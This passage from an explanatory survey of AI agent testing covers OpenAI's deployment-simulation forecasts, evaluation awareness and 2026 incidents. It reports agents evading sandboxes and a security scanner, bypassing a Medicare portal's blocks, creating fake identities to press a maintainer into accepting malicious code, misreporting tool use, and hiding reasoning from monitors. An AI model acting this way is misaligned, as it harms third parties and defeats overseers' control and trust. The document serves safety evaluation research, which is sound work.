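Final balances are also a crude way to compare failures. *AutoVend* (2026), a later test in which agents run vending machines, notes that they reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. It also describes two successors to the simulated shop, one that lasts a full year and one in which several agents compete. A longer run or added competition would not by itself show whether an agent gives in to customers who ask for discounts.

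*Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that the real shop's loss-making weeks largely disappeared after Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, added tools for tracking customers and costs, and made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. These changes came together, and staff had also grown tired of asking for discounts, so it is unclear how much each change helped.

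New failures appeared as the old ones became rarer. The agent was ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. It offered a member of staff a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, after a vote meant only to choose another agent's name. A test designer could now simulate customers who try these tricks, but would have had trouble thinking of them before real customers did.

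## Can a developer forecast how often a model will misbehave after release?

OpenAI has begun to test new models on real users' past conversations instead of inventing difficult customers. Its method, deployment simulation, gives a new model the openings of those conversations and has it respond, to forecast how often it will misbehave after release.

In the study, half of the forecasts for ordinary chat were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate OpenAI later measured. But only one release had forecasts fixed in advance, and those were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. One of them was too low by a factor of 21. The study does not compare forecasts for agents that use tools with their behaviour after release.

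### Replaying old conversations

The method comes from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Suppose people are using GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and the company is about to release GPT-5.4. The simulation works like this:

1. A program picks user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and deletes the rest. This opening is the prefix.
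2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in an environment that resembles the real ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. For each kind that OpenAI does track, a grader (another model, GPT-5 Thinking, with fixed instructions) decides whether the reply misbehaves. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader judges real GPT-5.4 conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

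Of the 20 categories tracked, eleven cover harmful content, such as hate and harassment, and most of the other nine cover deceptive behaviour. In "calculator hacking", for example, the model uses its web browser to do a calculation while behaving as though it had searched for information.

The result is a rate of failures, such as 12 bad replies per 100,000, not the number of faults that caused them. It cannot be used to calculate a catch rate, because people start new conversations after the release and none of these match a simulated run.

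Randomly sampling real users' messages avoids the usual bias towards difficult cases and makes a model much less likely to recognise the test. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts may not hold in those cases.

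The simulation also stops after one reply, so it misses any change in how users respond to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

### Measuring the error

The rates range from about 1 to more than 300 per 100,000 replies, so a difference of 10 would be trivial for one category and enormous for another. Williams and colleagues therefore use a multiplicative error. For a forecast r₁ and a measured rate r₂, it is

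error = max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

A perfect forecast has an error of 1. A forecast that is double or half the real rate has an error of 2.

The ratio can't be used if either rate is zero, so for K bad replies out of N, the researchers replace K/N with (K + ½)/(N + 1), the formula that Zhan and colleagues used for smart-home risks. If the simulation finds no bad replies in 200,000, the forecast becomes 0.25 per 100,000. If the real rate is 1 per 100,000, the error is a factor of 4 instead of infinite.

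### A strong correlation and a strong baseline

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares predicted and measured rates for 20 categories in each of three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). Across the 60 pairs, the correlation is 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The paper reports a median error of 1.5.

Both figures are less impressive than they look, because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others in every release. Recalculated from the published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing the rates measured for GPT-5.2. The median error is about 1.5 for both methods.

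The simulation's advantage lies in particular categories, and so do its worst mistakes. These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, in bad replies per 100,000:

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 |
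| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The forecast for lying about tools would have been valuable because it correctly predicted a threefold rise. The forecast for calculator hacking would have misled OpenAI because it predicted a sharp fall, but the rate tripled.

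Williams and colleagues had registered the prediction that simulation would beat the previous release's rates overall. To test it, they scored each forecast p against the K bad replies found among N real ones:

penalty = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

A forecast receives a larger penalty when it gave the actual count a lower probability. The simulation had a lower penalty than the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher (p = 0.66). Common categories have the most influence on this average. The simulation did worst relative to the old rates on fabricated facts, and without that category its average penalty would have been lower than theirs.

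A forecast that assumes no change is hard to beat when rates change little. The simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than that forecast in 3 of the 9 categories whose rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, and in 8 of the 11 whose rate changed more.

### Up or down

A developer deciding whether to release a model may care less about the exact rate of misbehavior than about whether it will rise. On this question, the researchers compared simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The prompts cover nine categories of harmful content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases.

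| Comparisons | Simulation right | Challenging prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by at least 1.5 times (13) | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| All (27) | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

Across all 20 categories, including those without challenging prompts, the simulation was right in 84% of the cases that changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the simulation predicted trends correctly 92% of the time, but it omitted that this figure applies only to large changes. Nobody knows before the release which rates will change that much, so a developer looking at all nine categories should expect accuracy closer to 74%.

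The challenging prompts also did badly partly because of one category, extremism. In all three comparisons, neither the old nor the new model gave any unsafe replies to the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, and the researchers counted it as wrong each time. Without extremism, simulation still leads on large changes, but only by 9 out of 10 to 7 out of 10.

The direction forecasts compare the old model's simulated rate with the new model's. If the simulator shows a behaviour at half its true rate in both models, the forecast direction will still be right even though the forecast rate is wrong. SIMPLER, the simulator for robot arms, could also compare models correctly when its rates were wrong.

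### When the forecasts were made

OpenAI registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The published GPT-5.4 figures use the April forecasts, which OpenAI did not have when it decided to release the model. The March forecasts did not clearly beat the old rates (p = 0.64) or the challenging prompts (p = 0.13).

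After seeing the results, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes in the baseline figures. Both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison. The simulation still beat the rates estimated from challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as a confirmed prediction. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts were entirely retrospective.

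### Splitting the error in two

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated ChatGPT differs from the real one, or because people write different things to the new model than they wrote to the old one. The researchers separated the two causes by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of prefixes:

- **Environment error.** They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the result with its real rate. The model and the users' messages are the same, so any difference comes mainly from the simulated environment.
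- **Prefix error.** They compared GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations with its simulated rate on its own. The environment is the same, so any difference comes from the conversations.

The two errors multiply, so a forecast can be fairly accurate even when both are large, if they run in opposite directions. For example, if the environment lowers a behaviour's estimated rate by a factor of three and the old conversations raise it by a factor of two, the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.5.

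The simulated environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind the real ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference but have not yet shown that the fix removes errors of this size.

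A developer can make this split only after the release, because it requires conversations with the new model. The split still helps with the next forecast.

The prefixes may become a bigger problem in future. While a single model was in use, the rate in a typical category varied more from week to week than it changed between releases. Some of that variation may come from adjustments OpenAI made during that time. The researchers suggest sampling only the most recent conversations, but a new tool or product could still attract requests that no earlier conversation contains. For example, if an agent can sign contracts for the first time, the developer has no past conversations to replay in which users asked it to sign one.

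### New kinds of misbehaviour

The grader can count only the categories it has instructions for, so the audit in step 3 has to find the rest. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 release would have found it. This is encouraging, but the behaviour was fairly common and OpenAI already knew about it when they ran the audit, so the result is closer to reproducing a known bug than discovering a new one.

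For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and an audit of 700,000 real conversations found none. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, and the researchers assumed that the audit would detect anything that appeared at least 10 times. An audit that never detected anything would have given the same result, so the result is weak evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

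OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the next model, gives some evidence on sensitivity. It describes a different monitor, which looks for misbehaviour by OpenAI's internal coding agents and rates its severity from 0 to 4. To imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI removed a known category from the monitor's instructions, then tested the monitor on examples of that category. Of the examples that had been rated 3, the monitor still rated 95% at 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half at 3. Human reviewers at the time looked mainly at cases rated 3 or 4, so they might have missed more than half of these examples.

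### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in every 10 million conversations. The chance that a simulation of 1 million conversations contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a developer would need to test about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If people then had 100 million conversations with the released model, the failure would happen about 10 times.

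OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at one failure in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has only a 63% chance of containing a failure. A single failure is also a poor basis for a forecast, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40 times lower to 5.6 times higher than the observed rate.

Researchers can estimate the rates of rarer failures by sampling more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting for the oversampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample replies to a given message from deliberately unsafe versions of the model. They count each harmful reply y as p(y)/q(y) of a case, where p(y) is the probability that the real model gives that reply and q(y) is the probability that the unsafe version does. If the unsafe version gives a harmful reply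 1,000 times as often as the real model, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a case.

Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe version of a model. They mix its predictions with those of the real model in varying proportions, then extrapolate to the real model alone. On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this took about one-thirtieth as many samples as plain sampling. The same reduction would cut the 30 million conversations to 1 million, but nobody has shown that it holds for a large commercial model. The extrapolation could also fail if the two versions misbehave in different ways.

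These methods help with rare replies to messages the tester already has, but not with failures that depend on a rare message, such as an unusual request missing from the sampled conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore still recommend separate tests that look for severe failures.

### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replaying a coding agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

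Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 records of work that OpenAI employees had done with Codex, the company's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4. They replayed these with GPT-5.5, and another copy of GPT-5.4 acted as the tool emulator. Unlike earlier emulators, which worked mostly from descriptions of the tools, it had four aids:

- the record of the original run, so that it can give the same answer to the same call and reproduce failures such as a dropped connection;
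- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands for real;
- a database of past tool calls and replies from other conversations;
- read-only access to some network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same final turn and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the emulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

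GPT-5.4 could therefore no longer tell the two apart, but the simulated replies may still be wrong. The same model wrote and judged them, so it may overlook its own typical mistakes. It could also miss the kind of error seen in *EnvSimBench*, where the reply is correct but the stored data is wrong.

A second check used GPT-5.4 to replay GPT-5.4's own earlier work. According to OpenAI, the simulated and real rates of misbehaviour matched "just about, within error bars". This is better evidence because it involves real rates, but it is also an easy case for the emulator, which can copy a tool's original reply whenever the agent repeats the original call. A new model will probably take different steps more often, and the record of the old run is least helpful for those steps.

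Unlike the chat forecasts, neither check is a forecast that was validated after release. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would be slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, mostly in minor ways. OpenAI's examples include starting work when the user had only asked a question and treating existing work as its own. The study does not compare these predictions with how GPT-5.5 behaved after release.

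OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card also states that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. Some of the drop could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitors missed. When METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, it warned that much lower misbehaviour rates in future models could mean that the models had learned to evade detection, and that checking this would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

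### Who can check the forecasts

OpenAI built the models, supplied the grader, wrote the grader's instructions and holds the private conversations. As of October 2026, nobody outside the company appears to have published a replication.

Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it tests the forecast only against what the grader flags, so the grader's mistakes stay hidden. If the grader misses half of all lies both times, a forecast of 100 per 100,000 will match the measured rate of 100, while the true rate is 200. OpenAI also suspects that the grader wrongly flags some replies as fabricated facts because personal details have been removed from the conversations.

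Outsiders can try a version of the method with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that users of older ChatGPT models agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using OpenAI's recent conversations. They were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders would usually have to grade responses without seeing the models' chains of thought. Hiding these from the grader raised the average error for the deceptive categories from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference could be chance.

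Forecasts based on WildChat are less accurate for agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the test with two more models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and measured rates. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11. In the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. That is hard to reconcile with an average error of 2.44. The extra models or a few categories with almost no cases may account for the discrepancy, but Sheahan and Carroll do not explain it. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools, so some loss of accuracy for agents is unsurprising.

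Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. Checking the ranking against real use would require the other companies to run the same grader on their private conversations and publish the rates.

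## Why can an agent pass in a sandbox and fail in deployment?

An agent can pass in a sandbox and fail in real use because it recognises the test and behaves differently, or because the test never creates the conditions that cause the failure. Conventional robot software fails only for the second reason. OpenAI's measurements show that a language model can distinguish almost every ordinary test from a real conversation, but there is less evidence that recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. Developers and testers who explained the failures they reported in 2026 mostly blamed tests designed for shorter tasks and incomplete instructions.

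### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), and Williams and colleagues used the same kind of measurement in their work on deployment simulation at OpenAI. Williams's team collected GPT-5.2's output from real ChatGPT conversations, simulated ones and a range of ordinary tests. Some of those tests check for misbehaviour, such as scheming or cheating on a task, and others measure skill, including SWE-bench and a mathematics competition.

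A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then read the full record of each conversation or test run and labelled it as real use or as a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of ordinary tests as tests. It also labelled 5.38% of the real conversations as tests.

The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called `solution.py`. Most of the real conversations that the model mislabelled seem to have come from people trying it out or wanting help with schoolwork. The result is therefore better evidence that ordinary tests look artificial than that the model has any special insight.

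An agent that can run commands can also search for clues about where it is running. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide its location from it. The agent still worked out that it was at AISI, identified one of the people running it, and pieced together when the institute had done some of its research.

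### Knowing, saying and acting

A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while taking one. Williams and colleagues therefore also used programs to monitor GPT-5.2's chain of thought. One looked for statements that the model was in an alignment test, meaning a test for misbehaviour. Another looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how people or programs will oversee the model's work.

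| Measure | Ordinary tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, labels the run a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model writes that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all the alignment tests, but in at most about a quarter of the runs did it write that it was being tested. In the other runs, it either did not consider the question or recognised the test without writing so, and a monitor that reads only the chain of thought cannot tell which. This problem may be growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, describes more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. He adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes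 without saying so.

The metagaming figures are harder to interpret because part of the difference between the tests and real conversations probably comes from the content of the tasks. Some of the tests used impossible programming tasks to see whether the model would cheat, and an impossible task gives a model good reason to consider how its work will be scored.

Deployment simulation largely avoided the problem. Its rates on all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations. This was a favourable case because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own earlier conversations rather than those of another model.

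A model's ability to recognize a test makes the result misleading only if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. In a hypothetical worst case, a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it believes are real and never in those it believes are tests. This hypothetical model distinguishes tests from real conversations as well as the copy of GPT-5.2 that did the labelling.

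- It mistakes 1.1% of the tests for real conversations, so it misbehaves in 0.011 × 0.01 = 0.011% of tests.
- It correctly recognises 94.62% of real conversations, so it misbehaves in 0.9462 × 0.01 = 0.95% of them.

The tests would understate the real rate by a factor of about 86. No one has measured an effect that large. Williams and colleagues offer weaker evidence. Their monitors flagged awareness and metagaming as affecting the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments. A model's written reasoning may not show what caused a decision, so the monitors could be wrong in either direction.

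*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports causal evidence that models act covertly less often when they are aware of being tested. The experiment changed whether the model thought it was in a test but kept the task the same. The scheming tests that the paper introduced, and that OpenAI reused, can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

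This evidence concerns failures that a model could choose to avoid. It has little bearing on mistakes such as exchanging one item when the customer wanted two, because an agent that misunderstands the shop's rule will make that mistake even if it recognises the test. Williams and colleagues found no statements about alignment testing in tests of skill.

Believing that it is being tested, rightly or wrongly, can also make an agent behave worse. Irregular, a company that tests the cybersecurity skills of AI models, ran exercises in which models had to break into a simulated system and find hidden information. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. The fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. An OpenAI model broke into the real website, apparently because it took the site for part of the simulation.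 It might have refused to attack a website it knew was real.

### A model that kept trying

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused limited internal use of an unreleased model after it failed in ways that existing tests had not revealed. The model was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture.

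In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions ask for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions and got around the sandbox's restrictions to post its method there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

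The model spent an hour looking for a way out of the sandbox. Earlier models in the same position had given up and left the GitHub step undone. A 20-minute test would have passed this model too. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so an agent may obey a restriction in a short test and break it later in a real task. Naïo's smoke test had a similar weakness because its conditions were too narrow to expose the U-turn fault.

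In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised its actions to get past. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a check that evaluates one action at a time could pass the whole sequence. The model openly told the user that it was avoiding the scanner, and OpenAI's account contains no evidence that it had recognised the earlier tests and hidden this tendency.

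OpenAI does not name the tests the model had already taken, so outsiders can't tell whether it had passed a test of the same behaviour (a false clearance) or had never been tested for it. A false clearance would mean that the sandbox or its checker was wrong and needs fixing, while a gap in coverage would call for more varied or longer tasks.

OpenAI later built new tests from the incidents and replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with a monitor that watches the work from start to finish. The model again took some unwanted actions. According to the company, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them than before and missed only low-severity ones.

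The ratings deserve some scepticism. In one "low-severity" case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on that machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out.

OpenAI warns that a replay does not always produce the same action, partly by chance and partly because the reconstruction is imperfect. It does not say how often the failures recurred or whether the GitHub case was among them. It reports that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which would be valuable evidence that sandbox results carry over. However, it gives no figures, and it introduced better training and monitoring at around the same time.

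The GitHub case is also an imperfect example of a deployment failure, because it occurred during an internal evaluation with real consequences rather than in ordinary use.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicines. According to Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, it found a way around the site's restrictions after the site blocked its access to certain information.

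OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. It told reporters that its models had been trying to look up answers to questions about Australia and "took actions we did not intend". Marles called the impact relatively minor.

OpenAI does not appear to have published which tests the model had passed beforehand, or whether it later reproduced the failure in a sandbox. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* notes that the access may have happened during testing rather than ordinary use. Without those facts, the case is not evidence for or against any particular sandbox.

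Like the model in the GitHub case, the agent met a barrier and kept looking for a way past it. A tester could build a mock statistics site that refuses some requests and see what the agent does next. The test would need no realistic data or simulated people.

The incident also shows how long a field failure can go unnoticed. OpenAI found it while reviewing its models' activity, a review that began after other incidents in July, and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's investigation will also examine why government systems did not detect the access. By contrast, the operators who watched Oz in the field could see it drive into the vegetables. If nobody notices an agent's failures, the field record will understate them, and a sandbox that missed the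 same failures will look more accurate than it is.

### A live internet and a simulated one

AISI has tested agents both on the live internet and in a full simulation. In July 2026, it ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. The agents had real internet access so they could download tools. AISI also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

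According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the 122 runs (8.2%). In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

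The figure of 19 actions overstates the number of separate problems. AISI says the actions form a few connected behaviours and come mainly from one agent's sustained effort. The 122 runs were also not independent trials, because a tester cannot reset the internet before each run as they can a sandbox. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts and materials it had left behind.

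AISI blames several features of its test. The task was hard, nobody had told the agents what they were not allowed to do with their internet access, and an error in some prompts led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also broke the limits in some runs that included the necessary instructions.

In September, AISI published results from tests that also simulated the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often three OpenAI models completed a supply-chain attack, which means inserting malicious code into software that other people will use.

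| | Live internet | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mythos 5 (43 runs), GPT-5.6 Sol (35), five others (44) | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 |
| What AISI counted | Runs with any unsanctioned action on the internet | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
| Result | Mythos 5: 9 runs (21%); GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 run (3%); others: none | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3%; GPT-5.5: none |

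The simulated rate of 29.2% and the live rate of 8.2% measure different things, so their ratio does not show that simulation exaggerates the problem by a factor of 3.6. The model with the highest rate in each test did not appear in the other test's results, and the tasks and instructions also differed. The live rate includes any action outside the permitted limits, while the simulated rate includes only complete attacks. No supply-chain attack succeeded in the live runs, so the live rate would be zero by the simulation's measure.

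GPT-5.6 Sol is the only model named in both sets of results, so comparing only its runs removes one of these differences. It took two unsanctioned actions on the live internet, both in the same run, and neither was a supply-chain attack. If its true rate of such attacks were 6.3% in both settings, the chance of seeing none in 35 live runs would be 0.937³⁵, or about 10%. The results are therefore compatible with either equal rates or a much lower rate on the live internet.

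A proper paired test would run the same model on the same task with real maintainers and real software. AISI could not do this responsibly because the attack might succeed. Developers may therefore never have the field results needed to check simulations of the most dangerous failures.

How realistic the simulated attacks are depends partly on the supervisor's replies. GPT-6 Astra often requested permission before attacking and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person might have refused, so the test setup may have caused some of these failures. But agents often work for hours with nobody watching, and an uninformative reply is realistic in those cases. Unclear limits don't explain all the attacks, because Astra still occasionally completed an attack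 on a simulated internet target after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

AISI says the main limitation of these tests is that the model may have realized it was in a simulation. If it did, it might have attacked more freely because nobody could be hurt, or less freely because it expected to be watched. In the live runs, AISI also could not establish when Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it thought it was in a fictional exercise.

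The simulated tests do show that testers can recreate this kind of failure once they know about it. AISI presents the tests as an example of how past incidents can help assess new models, so they are closer to the reproductions of known ArduPilot bugs than to the blind test of Oz. AISI acknowledges that finding failures no earlier model has shown is still an open problem.

### One model, four failure rates

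Published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the choice of test matters. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports how often the model tried to cheat in AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes a figure from one of OpenAI's tests.

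| Test | What counted as a failure | Share for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test of authorised limits | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% |
| AISI's cybersecurity tests | Trying to cheat | 12.6% |
| AISI's simulated internet | Completing a supply-chain attack | 6.3% |
| AISI's runs on the live internet | Any unsanctioned action on the internet | 3% |

The four shares range from 3% to 48%, and none is a forecast of how often the model will misbehave for ordinary customers. In the live and simulated tests, AISI had also switched off protections that the public versions have.

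The tests differ on which model ranks as safer, which makes their differences in difficulty matter more. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on OpenAI's test, far better than Sol's 48%. OpenAI also reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions in its browsing and workplace tests. In AISI's simulation, however, Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol.

Both results could be right if Astra respects a clearly stated target but is more willing, or more able, to carry out a long attack when the limits are less clear. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness to break the rules, so a more capable model can score worse without being more inclined to try. Astra might also have recognised one test more easily than the other. Borg and colleagues found a similar conflict between two car simulators, and they too would have needed field results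 to tell which was right.

### When a test causes the damage

A virtual robot cannot damage anything outside its simulator, but an agent in a sandbox could, because the sandbox runs on real computers, often with a network connection. Only the sandbox's settings keep the agent away from other people's systems, and in 2026 several of those settings were wrong or too weak.

| Who ran the test | What the agents reached | What let them out |
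|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | The agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity test |
| OpenAI | A public GitHub page | The agent got around the sandbox's restrictions |
| Irregular | A real website | A set-up error connected the test to the internet |
| Anthropic | The systems of three organisations | A set-up error left another company's test environment connected |
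| AISI | An open-source project and its maintainers | AISI had allowed internet access |

These events count as field failures here because the agents acted on real systems, even though the tasks were artificial. They show that a sandbox test can cause the harm its developers hoped to study safely. Because most of the tests asked the agent to attack something, and several ran without the usual protections, the events do not indicate how often agents would do the same in ordinary work.

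Restricting the sandbox makes it safer but less like deployment. AISI had allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it, and judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. It now plans to limit agents' connections, monitor runs in real time and check that each task has a permitted solution. AISI also advises testers to assume that a capable agent may try to exceed its limits, so that containment never depends on the agent's restraint.

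A sandbox can have set-up errors even when the internet is switched off. AISI switched it off for Zero Energy, a later and harder range that simulates a company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a mistake gave the models more initial access to the network than AISI had intended, so they did not have to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that were not cut short. The mistake endangered nobody outside the simulation. The next version will test the models from both outside and inside the network.

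## How many field trials does it take to trust a simulated result?

To show from field trials alone that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, a developer needs about 300 trials in a row without a failure. If the robot does sometimes fail, the developer can estimate its failure rate with fewer field trials by repeating some of the simulated cases in the field and using the differences to correct the other simulated results. In experiments with a robot arm, this reduced the number of field trials needed by at least 20% when simulated and real results agreed moderately well, but saved none when they did not.

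### New cases or repeated runs

Chance affects every test result, as the inconsistent verdicts on Oz and in RoboBugBench showed. A developer with time for 100 runs can try 100 cases once each, or fewer cases several times each.

*Testing a non-deterministic robot in simulation* found that running Oz in new fields triggered faults more efficiently than repeating runs in the same field. This is one case study, but there is a general reason to expect the result. Suppose a fault can appear in only 1 field in 20 and makes the robot fail half of its runs there. One run in each of 100 fields has a 92% chance of revealing the fault. Five runs in each of 20 fields have only a 63% chance, because those 20 may not include a field where the fault can appear.

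Repeating runs in the same field also adds less precision than doing the same number of runs in different fields. In the Oz study, all five runs gave the same result in 57 of the 80 fields. If the 400 runs had been independent, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of the 48% failure rate would have been 2.5 percentage points. It was about 5 points when recalculated from the published counts. One run in each of about 100 fields would have been just as precise.

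Repeating a run makes more sense when the question is about that particular case. In *RoboVAST*, Pasch and Wiest (2025) ran each of 300 indoor navigation tests three times to check assumptions such as "a robot can get through any doorway wide enough for it." A single lucky run could give the wrong answer.

### What a series of passes proves

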